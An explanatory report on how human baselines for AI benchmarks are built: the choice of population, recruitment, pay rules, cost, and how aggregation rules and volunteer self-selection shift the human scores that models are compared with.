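# Human baselines for language-model benchmarks: why they are hard to obtain and how volunteer studies go wrong

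## What a human baseline is and how one is made

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a benchmark, which researchers compare with an AI model's score. A benchmark is a set of questions, puzzles or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A reader who sees only that a model scored 10% cannot tell whether that is poor or impressive. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends using human scores to help interpret such results, provided the human scores are statistically robust. Claims that a model has matched or overtaken people depend on such a baseline, and therefore on which people were measured.

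*VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) uses four quite different human baselines. It gave OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol tools for storing and re-examining what appears on a screen, then compared the model with humans on four visual benchmarks. On ARC-AGI-3, a suite of games whose rules the player must discover, the baseline was the median first-time player from the general public. On GameWorld it was one computer science graduate student. On AI GameStore it was the median of players from Prolific, a crowd platform where people do short paid tasks online. On BabyVision it was the average of 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree. The model beat the student and the Prolific median, but on 39 questions about mazes and tangled lines it scored 63.2%, far below the 16 adults' 92.3%.

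Whether GPT-5.6 Sol with the VISTA tools beats the human baseline on GameWorld depends on which of two students is used as the baseline. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested each student on all 170 tasks, with at most 100 actions per task. One had never seen the games and completed 55.3% of the tasks. The other had studied the rules and practised the controls, and completed 77.1%. The model averaged 63.3% over three runs, 8 points above the first student and almost 14 below the second. Han and colleagues say they used the novice as their reference for first-time play. That is reasonable if the games were also new to the model, but they acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the games were in its training data.

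In this report, an item is one question, puzzle or task in a benchmark. A solver is a person who attempts items so that researchers can measure human performance. The target population is the group that the baseline should describe, such as all adults or working virologists. Solvers are usually a tiny part of the target population, and sometimes they do not belong to it.

Marking also requires a correct answer, and for some items the answer key is disputable. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 items from each of nine benchmarks of common sense and social reasoning and put them to 117 people from Prolific, who agreed with the published answers only 69.7% of the time on average. On a benchmark about whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, where guessing would give 50%. The answer key is more likely to be at fault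 there than people's ability to recognise support. The paper also distinguishes "human-level" performance, which means equal accuracy, from "human-like" performance, which means similar errors and similar doubts. An ordinary baseline can only be used to test for human-level performance.

### Several human scores from one set of answers

Suppose that three solvers attempt the same five items. The data here are invented.

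| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | right | right | right | right | wrong | 80% |
| Ben | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 40% |
| Chloe | wrong | right | right | wrong | wrong | 40% |
| Number right | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |

The average-solver score is the share of items that a typical solver gets right, here the mean of 80, 40 and 40, or 53%. The best individual score is Ana's 80%. The panel score is the share of items that at least a set number of people solved. If one solver is enough, the panel score is 100%, because every item had at least one solver. If two are required, it is 60%.

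A model that got 70% on these items would score higher than the average solver and the two-person panel rule but lower than Ana and the one-person rule, and all four are comparisons with "humans".

An expert score is the score of people with a stated qualification. The table does not give this score because it records marks but not credentials. If Ben is the only professional in the group, the expert score is 40%. Experts and top scorers are different people often enough that the two scores need separate names.

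Adding solvers to a group never lowers the best individual's score or the one-person panel score, and usually raises both. If each solver had an independent 50% chance on every item, at least one member of a ten-person panel would answer correctly 99.9% of the time, while the average solver's score would stay at 50%. Real solvers tend to miss the same items, so the effect is smaller in practice.

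### The steps, and the error at each

*A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) describes good practice for comparing people with algorithms and applies it in a study. Participants learned to recognise unfamiliar computer-generated objects from a few pictures. The study illustrates most of the seven steps below.

1. Choose a population. The researchers decide whom the score should describe, and whether they want novices, experts or both. The error here is a mismatch, in which readers apply the score to a group that nobody tested.

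2. Recruit solvers. Cowley and colleagues used the crowd platform Amazon Mechanical Turk, turned away anyone who had done their laboratory's tasks before, and advise against testing members of the research team. People who are easy to reach, or keen to take part, may be better or worse at the task than the population they stand for.

3. Pay them. Mechanical Turk pays by the task and not by the hour, so the team timed some pilot participants and set a rate worth roughly $15 an hour. Pay that rewards speed over care produces a score that reflects low effort as well as ability.

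4. Test them. People and model should face the same items under conditions as similar as the researchers can make them; in this study, blurred reminder pictures kept the limits of human memory from deciding the result. Any leftover difference in time, tools, instructions or practice can pass for a difference in ability.

5. Handle incomplete data. Some solvers quit and some click without reading, so the team made 10% of the trials attention checks or items with an obvious answer, and analysed the 134 people who remained after quality checks. If weaker solvers leave or fail the checks more often, the average of those who remain is too high.

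6. Aggregate. Fifty different people answered each trial, and the team reported the mean with a 95% confidence interval, a range computed by a method that covers the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The choice of rule can shift the human score by tens of points, as with Ana, Ben and Chloe, though no one has answered anything differently.

7. Compare. The researchers set the human score beside the model's. The error at this last step is to read a gap as real when it is smaller than the uncertainty in the two scores.

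A single overall average would also have hidden the main finding of that study. On hard items from classes with five example pictures, the algorithm scored 79.6% and people scored 71.9%, but on those from a class with only one, the algorithm scored 36.7% and people scored 70.4%.

A reader can check these steps only if the researchers report them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations in AI developers' model reports, covers the number of participants, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, what resources they had during the test, and any difference between the human test and the model's. Under the standard, a developer without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

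### GLUE in 2019

Older baselines often fell well short of that. A 2015 claim that an image classifier had exceeded human performance rested on one human annotator, as Cowley and colleagues point out. The human score for GLUE, a set of nine English language-understanding tasks, was produced much more carefully, but it still leaves many questions unanswered.

When GLUE launched, the average model score was 70.0. By 24 May 2019 the best model had reached 83.9, and Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured human performance to see how much room for improvement was left. They hired workers through a crowd platform named Hybrid. For each task, workers read brief instructions and practised on 20 examples, five to a page, with a button that revealed the correct labels. Workers needed at least 65% right to continue. The researchers set this threshold low because the platform could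 not stop workers from changing their answers after pressing the button. Practice paid an average of $7.60 an hour and the main work $17. Five workers then labelled each of 500 test items per task (145 for the smallest task). The researchers took the majority answer as the human answer, except on one rating task, where they averaged the five ratings. The overall human score was 87.1.

The GLUE baseline mostly measured the workers' majority vote. On a yes-or-no item, a majority vote among five people is right when at least three of them are right. If each worker independently has an 80% chance of being right, the majority is right 94% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is right only 32% of the time. Voting helps on items that most people get right and hurts on items that most get wrong. Since the GLUE workers did well on most tasks, it probably raised their overall score.

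Other features of the study lowered the human score. When the task was to decide whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing, the models beat the workers by more than 12 points on one of the two measures. BERT, Google's language model at the time, had trained on 364,000 labelled examples of that task, while the workers had seen 20, and Nangia and Bowman found it hard to write short instructions that matched the dataset's labels. With no more than 500 training examples per task, BERT's overall score fell from 80.5 to 68.5. On a grammar task, the crowd workers' majority vote scored 66.4, compared with 71.3 for the linguistics PhD students used in earlier research. The paper's subtitle fairly describes the estimate as "conservative".

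Models passed the GLUE human baseline in about six weeks. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) reported a best model score of 88.4 as of early July 2019, 1.3 points above the human score, and introduced a harder benchmark in response. They specify in the abstract that models had surpassed "non-expert humans". It is hard to tell whether the 1.3-point lead was real, because the GLUE study gave no measure of how much workers differed from one another, an omission that Cowley and colleagues later criticised.

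*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), a critique of baselines in natural-language understanding, reports that SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, also took its human scores from majority votes, and that some of its tasks admitted only workers who had scored at or above the median in training. The human scores on those tasks therefore reflect the combined answers of workers from the upper half of the crowd.

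### Three claims that a baseline may have to support

The most modest claim a human baseline can support is that people can do the task. This matters because a benchmark full of broken or impossible items would make any model look bad. A few capable solvers are enough to establish the claim, and a panel score works well because the question is whether anyone can find the answer. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had 16 adults with degrees attempt all 388 items, and they averaged 94.1%. The best model tested, in January 2026, got 49.7%. These results are strong evidence that the items are solvable and that the model was failing at something people can do, but weak evidence about adults in general, most of whom have no degree. *BabyVision* also gave 20 of the items to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each age group, and noted that they all came from one school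 and that other populations might differ.

A second claim is that a model matches a typical person. Testing it requires solvers who resemble the target population and a score that is an average or a median, because a panel or a best individual is not typical. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *AI GameStore*. They had 106 people from Prolific, with a mean age of 39, each play ten games from a pool of 100, for two minutes per game, and set the median human score on every game to 100. In February 2026 the best model averaged 8.5 on that scale. By October, GPT-5.6 Sol with the VISTA tools scored between 120 and 149 in three runs on the ten public games. In both results, "typical" means only a Prolific user in the first two minutes of an unfamiliar game, and each median comes from about eleven players.

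The claim that a model exceeds experts is the most demanding, because it requires solvers with a stated qualification that fits the task, working under conditions that let them show their skill. The "Expert Player" in GameWorld is a student who had practised, so the 77.1% is a useful measure of trained play but not of the best that skilled gamers can do. Using a crowd score in place of an expert one can wrongly suggest that a model exceeds experts. On GLUE's grammar task, a model scoring 68 would have beaten the crowd workers' 66.4 but trailed the linguistics students by more than three points.

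## Choosing, finding and paying solvers

Each of these claims requires different people, so researchers need to choose a target population before recruiting. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for testing general mental ability, divides cognition into ten faculties, including attention, memory, reasoning and social cognition. On tasks for each faculty, it would compare an AI system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education (a high-school degree in the US).

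They give two reasons, which conflict. They want to sample widely to capture the full range of human ability. But they also want to know how a system would cope in real-world situations, which demand knowledge and skills that people develop fully only in adulthood and typically sharpen through schooling. Meeting the second aim means excluding children and adults who left school early, which raises the baseline if those adults would score lower. For example, if 80% of adults met the requirement and averaged 60% on a test, while the rest averaged 45%, the average for all adults would be 57%. A model that scored 58% would then beat the average for all adults but not the proposed baseline. Researchers can reasonably choose either population as long as they name it.

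Under the proposal, a system's result for each faculty is the percentage of the sample that it outperforms. A system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile would match nearly everyone. However, Burnell and colleagues caution that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full scope of human ability. In a sample of 500 adults, only about five score above the 99th percentile, and those five may well not include a virologist.

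A claim about a model's ability to do professional work needs an expert baseline. Most adults know no virology, so their median score on a hard virology test would be close to chance, and a model could beat that median while knowing very little. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends expert performance as often the most informative baseline in chemistry and biology, because people commonly treat expert level as the threshold for high competence. Burnell and colleagues hold that cognitive tests are no substitute for testing a system on the work it will actually do.

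### Where solvers come from

Crowd platforms reach adults who have a computer, some spare time and an interest in small online payments. They miss people who are rarely online or can earn much more elsewhere. Researchers can screen workers, but the usual screens measure reliability. For a study of writing with AI, *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) admitted only fluent English speakers in the US or UK who had completed at least 500 tasks on Prolific, with at least 98% of their past work approved. Someone who has completed 500 tasks is well practised at following instructions on a screen, which may help on an unfamiliar test. Their approval rate shows that earlier clients accepted their work, but it is weak evidence of how well they reason. The study paid $5 for about 25 minutes, or roughly $12 an hour.

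Pay rates vary widely between platforms. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of social behaviour in games where players' interests partly conflict, took its human baseline from 50 workers on Alibaba's crowd platform at 25 yuan an hour, about $3.50. All 50 did all 24 tasks. The paper describes them as a convenience sample and says the results do not estimate the social preferences of a population. Researchers who want a sample closer to DeepMind's can set quotas for age, sex, region and education, but quotas cannot correct for the fact that everyone on the platform has chosen to do paid online tasks.

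In-person test centres let staff check who is taking the test and whether they are using a phone. However, the centres exclude most people who live far away or are busy during opening hours. They also cost more than remote testing, because researchers must pay for rooms, staff and solvers' travel time. If a one-hour test requires an hour of travel, a solver needs twice the fee to earn the same hourly rate as at home. Supervising solvers by recording them costs less. For the baselines in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), professionals worked remotely while software captured their screens and audio for later review.

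Students are easy for academics to recruit. Chen, Wang and Wang (2026), in *ARCANA*, used a university platform to recruit undergraduates to solve puzzles in which coloured grids represent real things, such as melting ice or candles on a cake. Eighty students gave usable answers, and 58% of those answers were exactly right. The researchers wanted people who would recognise the objects and physical laws behind the puzzles, and they warn that the score may not apply to other groups. Only one of six undergraduates solved a puzzle based on Kepler's second law of planetary motion, and the researchers suspect that the others did not know the law or had forgotten it. Older adults who left school decades ago might therefore do worse on such puzzles without being any worse at analogy. Staff are even easier to recruit, but they may have seen the test items or know what result their colleagues hope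 for.

Recruiting through personal networks has a similar problem. In snowball sampling, participants bring in people they know. *PICon* (2026), which tests whether AI agents playing a fixed character give consistent answers under questioning, used this method to recruit 63 people for comparison. Most were in their 20s to 40s, and the sample skewed towards Korean nationals. The researchers recruited in waves, increasing the total from 20 to 30, 41, 53 and 63 people, and stopped because no new wave had changed the human scores significantly. That is weak evidence of a sound baseline, because each test compared the enlarged group with the previous one, so 53 people were in both groups in the last comparison. Even a stable average would describe only the social circles the recruiters could reach, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

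Contests draw people who already enjoy the kind of problem on the test and think they might win. Many people who know they would do only moderately well don't enter. Earlier rounds check skill better than any questionnaire, and if a contest already exists, its results may cost a benchmark's developers nothing. Contest results are therefore a good source for the best individual score but a poor one for the average solver's score.

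### Finding experts

Researchers who need experts usually go through professional contacts or freelance marketplaces, but crowd platforms can also supply people with professional backgrounds. *ExpertQA* (2023) recruited 484 of them in 26 countries through Prolific, requiring formal education in a field and at least three years' work in it. They wrote questions and judged AI answers to them, which is annotation rather than a human baseline. *ExpertQA* paid them $15 an hour, with extra when the work ran long. Credentials and years of work show that someone belongs to a profession but not how good they are at it, and $15 an hour seems unlikely to attract many leading specialists.

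A sample task is a more direct check. METR, a research group, measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by how long skilled people need to do them. Its early 2025 advertisement, *Contractor Software Engineers*, offered $100 an hour for baseline work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Applicants did not need formal credentials, but they did a paid assessment task that METR expected to take between 15 minutes and eight hours. This method spends money on people who turn out to be unsuitable. It also changes whom the baseline describes, because those who pass do well on METR's kind of task and may be better at it than typical working engineers.

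Two groups of freelancers hired through the marketplace Upwork answered questions from GPQA, a 2023 set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Those who had a PhD in the question's field, or were studying for one, answered 65% correctly. Specialists from other fields answered 34% correctly, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. Guessing among the four options would give 25%.

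GPQA paid bonuses to people who answered questions correctly. It also paid bonuses to question writers when specialists got their question right and highly educated outsiders got it wrong. This is a sensible way to obtain hard but answerable questions, but it also led writers to look for questions that separate the two groups. That helps to explain the 31-point gap between them, which probably overstates how far specialists exceed outsiders on ordinary questions in their field. A METR staff member, writing in a personal capacity in *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), puts the cost of GPQA at around $100,000 and recalls that the sum shocked many academics.

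"Specialist" can be a loose term even when researchers match people to questions. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked models and people to predict the results of recent experiments, using 405 questions from 33 subfields of physics, chemistry and biology. The researchers recruited separate experts to write the questions and to provide the human baseline, which is good practice because the writers already knew the answers. The published percentages fit a baseline group of 39 people, of whom 29 had doctorates, seven had master's degrees and three had bachelor's degrees. They also imply 19 biologists, 13 chemists and seven physicists, who had nine subfields of physics to cover. Each person answered questions twice, first without and then with notes on the scientific background.

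The experts were right about 20% of the time, and the 15 models scored between 14% and 26%. Sehwag and colleagues say they assigned questions so that evaluators stayed "within their area of active research expertise", but their table of assignments casts some doubt on this. It lists zoology among the specialities of the people covering particle physics, quantum physics and optics, and digital technologies applied to education among those for analytical chemistry. These labels may record an old degree and leave out more relevant experience. If they are accurate, some of the experts answered questions outside their field, and the human score is too low as a measure of specialists. For example, if a quarter of the answers came from people outside their field and only 5% of those were right, the remaining answers would have to be right 25% of the time to produce the overall 20%, which is almost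 level with the best model.

There is also evidence that the group had real expertise. The experts were right about 80% of the time on questions they rated most predictable without running the experiment, compared with about 5% on those they rated least predictable. The models' ratings of their own chances of being right had little relation to their accuracy.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, went further in preparing their experts. Their benchmark has eight AI research tasks in which a person or model plans experiments and a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. They recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to their task, who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each expert did 4 to 16 hours of paid reading and wrote a short literature review. At least two experts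 attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline. The experts varied widely, so this baseline represents the best of two or three well-prepared specialists.

### What each payment rule rewards

A flat fee rewards speed, so careful workers tend to earn less per hour than hasty ones unless the researchers reject hasty work. In the Prolific writing study, a person who finished in 15 minutes would have earned $20 an hour, and one who took 40 minutes $7.50.

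Hourly pay removes that pressure but gives solvers a reason to work slowly, so their time needs to be limited or tracked. *SUPER* (2024), a benchmark about getting code from research papers to run, paid freelancers $30 to $40 an hour to write reference solutions. It capped each task at four hours, with up to two more in some cases. A cap limits spending, but solvers who would have succeeded with more time are counted as failing. METR let its contractors take breaks, but timed them while they worked and expected them to work quickly.

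A bonus for each correct answer rewards effort and checking. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of payment in studies of people making decisions with AI, finds that performance-based bonuses are the most common kind and that researchers choose the maximum bonus by rule of thumb. One study in the review added £0.50 for each correct answer. But in a baseline study, such a bonus makes guessing worthwhile whenever wrong answers carry no penalty, and it increases the reward for asking a friend or a chatbot. If the advertisement mentions the bonus, the study may also attract people who expect to do well.

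Some payment rules reward both accuracy and speed. *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (2023) paid crowd workers about $12 an hour plus a bonus for each correct answer. The bonus shrank as response time grew, and only answers within 30 seconds earned the full amount. Suppose such a rule pays $1.50 for a quick correct answer and $1 for a slow one. A solver who is right 60% of the time when hurrying and 85% when taking care would earn an average of 90 cents per quick answer and 85 cents per slow one. The solver would therefore earn slightly more by hurrying, which would lower the measured accuracy by 25 percentage points.

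METR's advertisement also offered bonuses for speed, with more justification, because METR wanted to know how long skilled people need. On a task that takes eight hours on average, a successful solver received an extra $400, and the fastest successful solver another $800. Both bonuses were on top of basic pay, which came to $800 for eight hours' work. If nobody succeeded, all the solvers shared the bonus, which gave them some reason to attempt tasks that looked impossible. But people racing for a bonus probably finish a task faster than they would in an ordinary working week.

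Solvers' behaviour depends on the payment promise they read beforehand. The instructions in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* promised bonuses for quality, but the researchers later gave everyone the same small amount to avoid judging the stories subjectively. This could not have affected the results, because they paid it long after the work was done. Doing this regularly would be risky on a platform where the same workers return for later studies.

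A bonus changes solvers' incentives, but it is harder to establish whether it raises their scores on a reasoning test. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) describes an experiment well designed to separate the effect of how much workers are paid from the effect of tying pay to performance. Workers looked at 20 pairs of images and said whether each pair was identical. One group received a base payment of $1.50. Another received $0.50 and learned, after accepting the task, that it would get an extra $1 regardless of performance. A third could earn the extra $1 only by labelling at least 80% of the pairs correctly. After testing several kinds of task, the paper concludes that performance pay improves quality only where more effort produces better work.

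Extra effort plainly helps people find small differences between pictures. On reasoning puzzles, it helps a solver who needs to check an answer more than one who cannot see the rule. In nearly 11% of answers in ARCANA, the undergraduate had grasped the rule but made a small slip, typically one or two wrong cells, which another look might have caught. These slips occurred even though every correct answer earned a bonus. All the solvers were offered the bonus, so the study cannot show how many more slips there would have been without it.

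In ARCANA, solvers who completed and submitted the whole session received a fixed payment plus a small bonus for each correct answer. According to the consent form, they could withdraw at any time "without penalty", but anyone who stopped would receive no compensation. People who failed the attention check also went unpaid. They had to solve a sample puzzle about gravity to pass, so the check tested a little ability as well as attention.

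The 80 undergraduates supplied about 21 answers each on average and had up to 120 hours to finish. Someone tired of the puzzles after 15 would lose all their pay by stopping, but only a few small bonuses by answering the rest carelessly. Paying only those who finish keeps weaker solvers in the data but may lower the quality of their last answers. It may also put off people who doubt they can finish. These effects push the average score in opposite directions, and Chen and colleagues used only this payment rule, so its net effect is unknown. Paying for each item attempted, with a bonus for accuracy, would avoid the all-or-nothing choice.

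### The cost of a short test and of a long one

The basic cost of a baseline is the number of items multiplied by the solvers per item, the hours per attempt and the hourly rate. Here is the same design at two lengths. The two Prolific-scale crowd studies above paid $12 an hour, and METR's basic offer is $100 an hour.

| | Short puzzles, crowd workers | Eight-hour tasks, experts |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 100 | 100 |
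| Solvers per item | 10 | 10 |
| Time per attempt | 5 minutes | 8 hours |
| Total working time | 83 hours | 8,000 hours |
| Hourly rate | $12 | $100 |
| Total pay | $1,000 | $800,000 |

The second baseline costs 800 times as much as the first, mostly because its tasks are longer, which multiplies the bill by 96. The higher rate accounts for the rest. The first baseline takes 100 minutes from each of 50 people and also incurs the platform's fees. The second takes about four years of full-time work by one person, or just over a month from each of 46 people. If every attempt succeeded, METR's bonuses would add $480,000.

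According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of its original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less, and it needed longer ones because models were improving so fast. The staff member who recalled GPQA's price estimates that two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than $1 million. That is over $300 an hour, while METR's advertisement offered at most $250. The estimate makes sense if it assumes higher rates or includes the added cost of screening, failed attempts and checking.

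Researchers can cut costs by using fewer solvers or fewer items. With two solvers per item instead of ten, the eight-hour design costs $160,000, but each item's human result then depends on two people. TasteVal kept about three experts per task and cut the number of tasks to eight. Its experts worked a median of 67 hours at an average of $119 an hour. Jaffe and Sherburn put the average cost of a human attempt at $9,123, including computing, while an attempt by the best model cost $282. The 24 human attempts cost about $219,000 in total.

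Few skilled people can leave their jobs for weeks, even if they are paid. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, and he doubts that METR could find enough experienced programmers willing to do it. Fewer programmers may now want to work without AI. *Cyborg evals* quotes a METR survey from February 2026 in which 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks from a study because they did not want to do them without AI.

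When a measured baseline is too expensive, an estimate may take its place. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR wanted to compare what it costs AI agents and people to make a small language model train faster. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors to a public project with that goal, and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each past improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. METR stresses that the figure is very uncertain. The contributors said they had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work.

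## Why volunteers differ from the people they stand for

Even well-paid solvers decide for themselves whether to take part, and unpaid solvers have little reason to do so unless the task appeals to them. To be included in a baseline, a person has to see the call for solvers, answer it and finish the test. The websites they visit and the people they know affect whether they see it. They are more likely to answer if the task sounds enjoyable, they expect to do well and they have a free evening. If ability affects any of these steps, the people who supply the scores will be better or worse at the task than the target population.

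Volunteers can score higher or lower than the people they stand for would. A request for help with logic puzzles, like a contest, mostly attracts enthusiasts and confident people, who are often good at the task. But someone who takes part out of boredom and loses nothing by guessing may score well below their ability.

TestMyBrain.org, a research website that tells volunteers how their results compare with the average, seems to attract both people who are curious about their brains and people who are bored. Germine, Nakayama and colleagues (2012) report in *Is the Web as good as the lab?* that the most popular search terms leading to the site were "brain test" and "brain tests", and that one of its top sources of traffic was i-am-bored.com.

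### A model of self-selection

A simple model shows how far self-selection can move a score. Suppose that ability, θ, follows a standard normal distribution in the target population, and that each person has a small chance of volunteering, proportional to exp(bθ). The number b measures how strongly ability affects volunteering, and when it is positive, abler people volunteer more often.

To find the distribution of ability among volunteers, multiply the population's distribution by the chance of volunteering and rescale the result so that it totals one. The normal curve is proportional to exp(−θ²/2), so the product is proportional to

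exp(−θ²/2 + bθ) = exp(b²/2) × exp(−(θ − b)²/2).

The constant factor exp(b²/2) cancels in the rescaling, leaving a normal curve with mean b and standard deviation 1. The volunteers are therefore as varied as the population, but their whole distribution is shifted by b.

If ability is normally distributed and each additional standard deviation of it doubles the chance of volunteering, the average volunteer is 0.69 standard deviations above the population mean, or more able than about 76% of the population.

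We can turn ability into a score with a probit rule, under which a person of ability θ solves an item of difficulty d with probability Φ(θ − d). Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. In a group with mean ability m and standard deviation 1, the share who solve the item is Φ((m − d)/√2). The √2 appears because differences in ability and luck on the item each contribute a variance of 1. When d is 0, half the population solves the item, compared with Φ(0.69/√2), or 69%, of the volunteers.

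| Share of the population who solve the item | Volunteers, if each standard deviation of ability doubles the chance of volunteering | Volunteers, if it halves the chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 4% |
| 20% | 36% | 9% |
| 50% | 69% | 31% |
| 80% | 91% | 64% |

An AI model that solved 60% of the items in the 50% row would score above the population but below the volunteers in the middle column. On the hardest items, self-selection more than doubles the human score.

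The doubling is an assumption, but several modest effects could produce it. If a standard deviation of ability raises the chances of seeing the call, answering it and finishing by 26% each, the chance of doing all three doubles, because 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is about 2. A researcher who examined only one of these steps might find little to worry about. The model works only if nearly everyone has a small chance of volunteering, since exp(bθ) grows without limit and a probability cannot exceed one. This condition is realistic when a few hundred volunteers stand for all adults.

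### Why more volunteers do not cure the bias

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for how far a sample's average lies from the population's:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of scores across the population. The term ρ is the correlation between a person's score and whether they took part (1 if they did, 0 if they did not), calculated over the whole population, including people who never saw the call for volunteers.

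The formula follows from writing the sample average as the population average of score times participation, divided by f. Subtracting the population's average score leaves the covariance between score and participation, divided by f. That covariance equals ρ times σ times the standard deviation of participation, which is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing by f gives the formula. Because these steps are only algebra, the formula holds for every sample, however the researchers obtained it.

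Suppose that 100 people volunteer from a population of a million, that the correlation is 0.01 and that scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. The fraction f is 0.0001, so the middle term is almost exactly 100, and the error is 0.01 × 100 × 20, or 20 points. If the whole population would average 50%, the volunteers would average 70%. The 100 volunteers therefore estimate the population average about as well as one person drawn at random, whose score would also typically miss it by about 20 points.

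When only one person in 10,000 takes part, even strong selection can produce a correlation as small as 0.01. In the model above, an error of one standard deviation means that b is 1, so each standard deviation of ability multiplies the chance of volunteering by about 2.7. If each standard deviation only doubles that chance, the correlation is 0.007, and the 100 volunteers give an estimate about as accurate as one from two people drawn at random.

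Increasing the number of volunteers to 10,000 would not reduce the error if the researchers found the extra volunteers by running the same advertisement for longer. The new volunteers would resemble the old ones and also average 70%, so the error would still be 20 points. The formula would give an error of only 2 points if the correlation stayed at 0.01, but in this case it rises to 0.1. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to researchers who had used Meng's formula to criticise large surveys, stresses that a higher correlation does not necessarily mean that selection has become worse.

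The confidence interval does shrink, from about 4 points either side of 70% to 0.4, so the researchers become much more certain of the wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox.

Polls and health surveys provide real examples whose errors can be measured against later official figures. For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it to a large survey. At that size, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than answers from a random sample of 400. The problem persisted in 2024. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) finds that estimates of Trump's vote were within the usual margin of error in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but missed by more than ten standard errors in the states with the largest samples,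 including California and Texas.

*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) compares two surveys of first COVID-19 vaccinations in India in 2021. Both overestimated the share of adults vaccinated. The survey with a median sample of 25,000 was further from the official figure than the other, which was more carefully designed and had a median sample of 2,700.

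A sample cannot show the correlation between score and participation, because everyone in it took part. Meng could calculate the equivalent correlation for polls because the election supplied the true result. Benchmark researchers are in a worse position than pollsters because no one will ever know what all adults would have scored on a set of reasoning puzzles.

Small samples are just as biased as large ones, but their confidence intervals are wider and so more likely to contain the population average. Suppose self-selection adds 4 points to the average score and scores have a standard deviation of 20. A formula in Meng's paper gives the chance that an ordinary 95% interval still contains the population average.

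| Volunteers | Width of the interval | Chance that it contains the population average |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | ±8 points | 84% |
| 100 | ±4 points | 50% |
| 400 | ±2 points | 2% |

### Good data from unusual people

In the 1970s the psychologists Robert Rosenthal and Ralph Rosnow reviewed the evidence on how people who volunteer for research differ from those who do not. On average, volunteers were better educated, more sociable, more interested in the topic and of higher social class, and they had higher IQ scores and a greater need for approval. Education, IQ and interest would tend to raise scores on a reasoning benchmark. Need for approval might raise them too, if it makes people try harder. But these are general tendencies, and they do not give the value of b for any particular call for volunteers.

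When experiments moved online, researchers worried more about the opposite bias, that anonymous, unpaid volunteers might be careless, distracted or dishonest. Germine and colleagues tested this by comparing visitors to TestMyBrain.org with people recruited in more traditional ways. They looked at average scores, the spread of scores and reliability, meaning how consistently different parts of a test rank people.

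On a test of memory for faces, 4,080 web volunteers scored higher than one published laboratory sample, about the same as a second and lower than a third. Germine and colleagues then compared female volunteers with students of the same ages at Wellesley College, a selective women's college in the US. The two groups did equally well at recognising faces and at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. The volunteers did worse at remembering word pairs and strings of digits, two tests on which people with higher IQs tend to do better.

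The last comparison was with members of an Australian twin register, who took the same tests online after researchers contacted them individually. This time the volunteers did better than the twins on word pairs, digits and faces, and equally well on a test of memory for abstract art. Across all the comparisons, the volunteers' data were as reliable as the other groups'. Germine and colleagues conclude that data from unpaid web volunteers can be as good as laboratory data, but warn that this may not hold for every task or every source of volunteers.

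These results are convincing evidence about data quality, but they are much less reassuring about representativeness, which a baseline also needs. Judging by the published statistics, volunteers from one website scored about 0.4 standard deviations below the Wellesley students on word pairs and about 0.7 above the twins. All three groups supplied usable data but would have produced quite different human baselines.

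Germine and colleagues suggest that the twins scored lower because twins have slightly lower IQs on average. The childhood difference they cite is six points, or 0.4 standard deviations, and it shrinks by adulthood, so it seems too small to explain the whole gap. Some of the rest may be because other participants selected themselves by looking for a brain test.

Reliability and spread are also poor ways to detect self-selection. In the model above, volunteers have the same spread of ability as the population, however large b is. A test can rank them consistently even when nearly all of them would rank high in the population.

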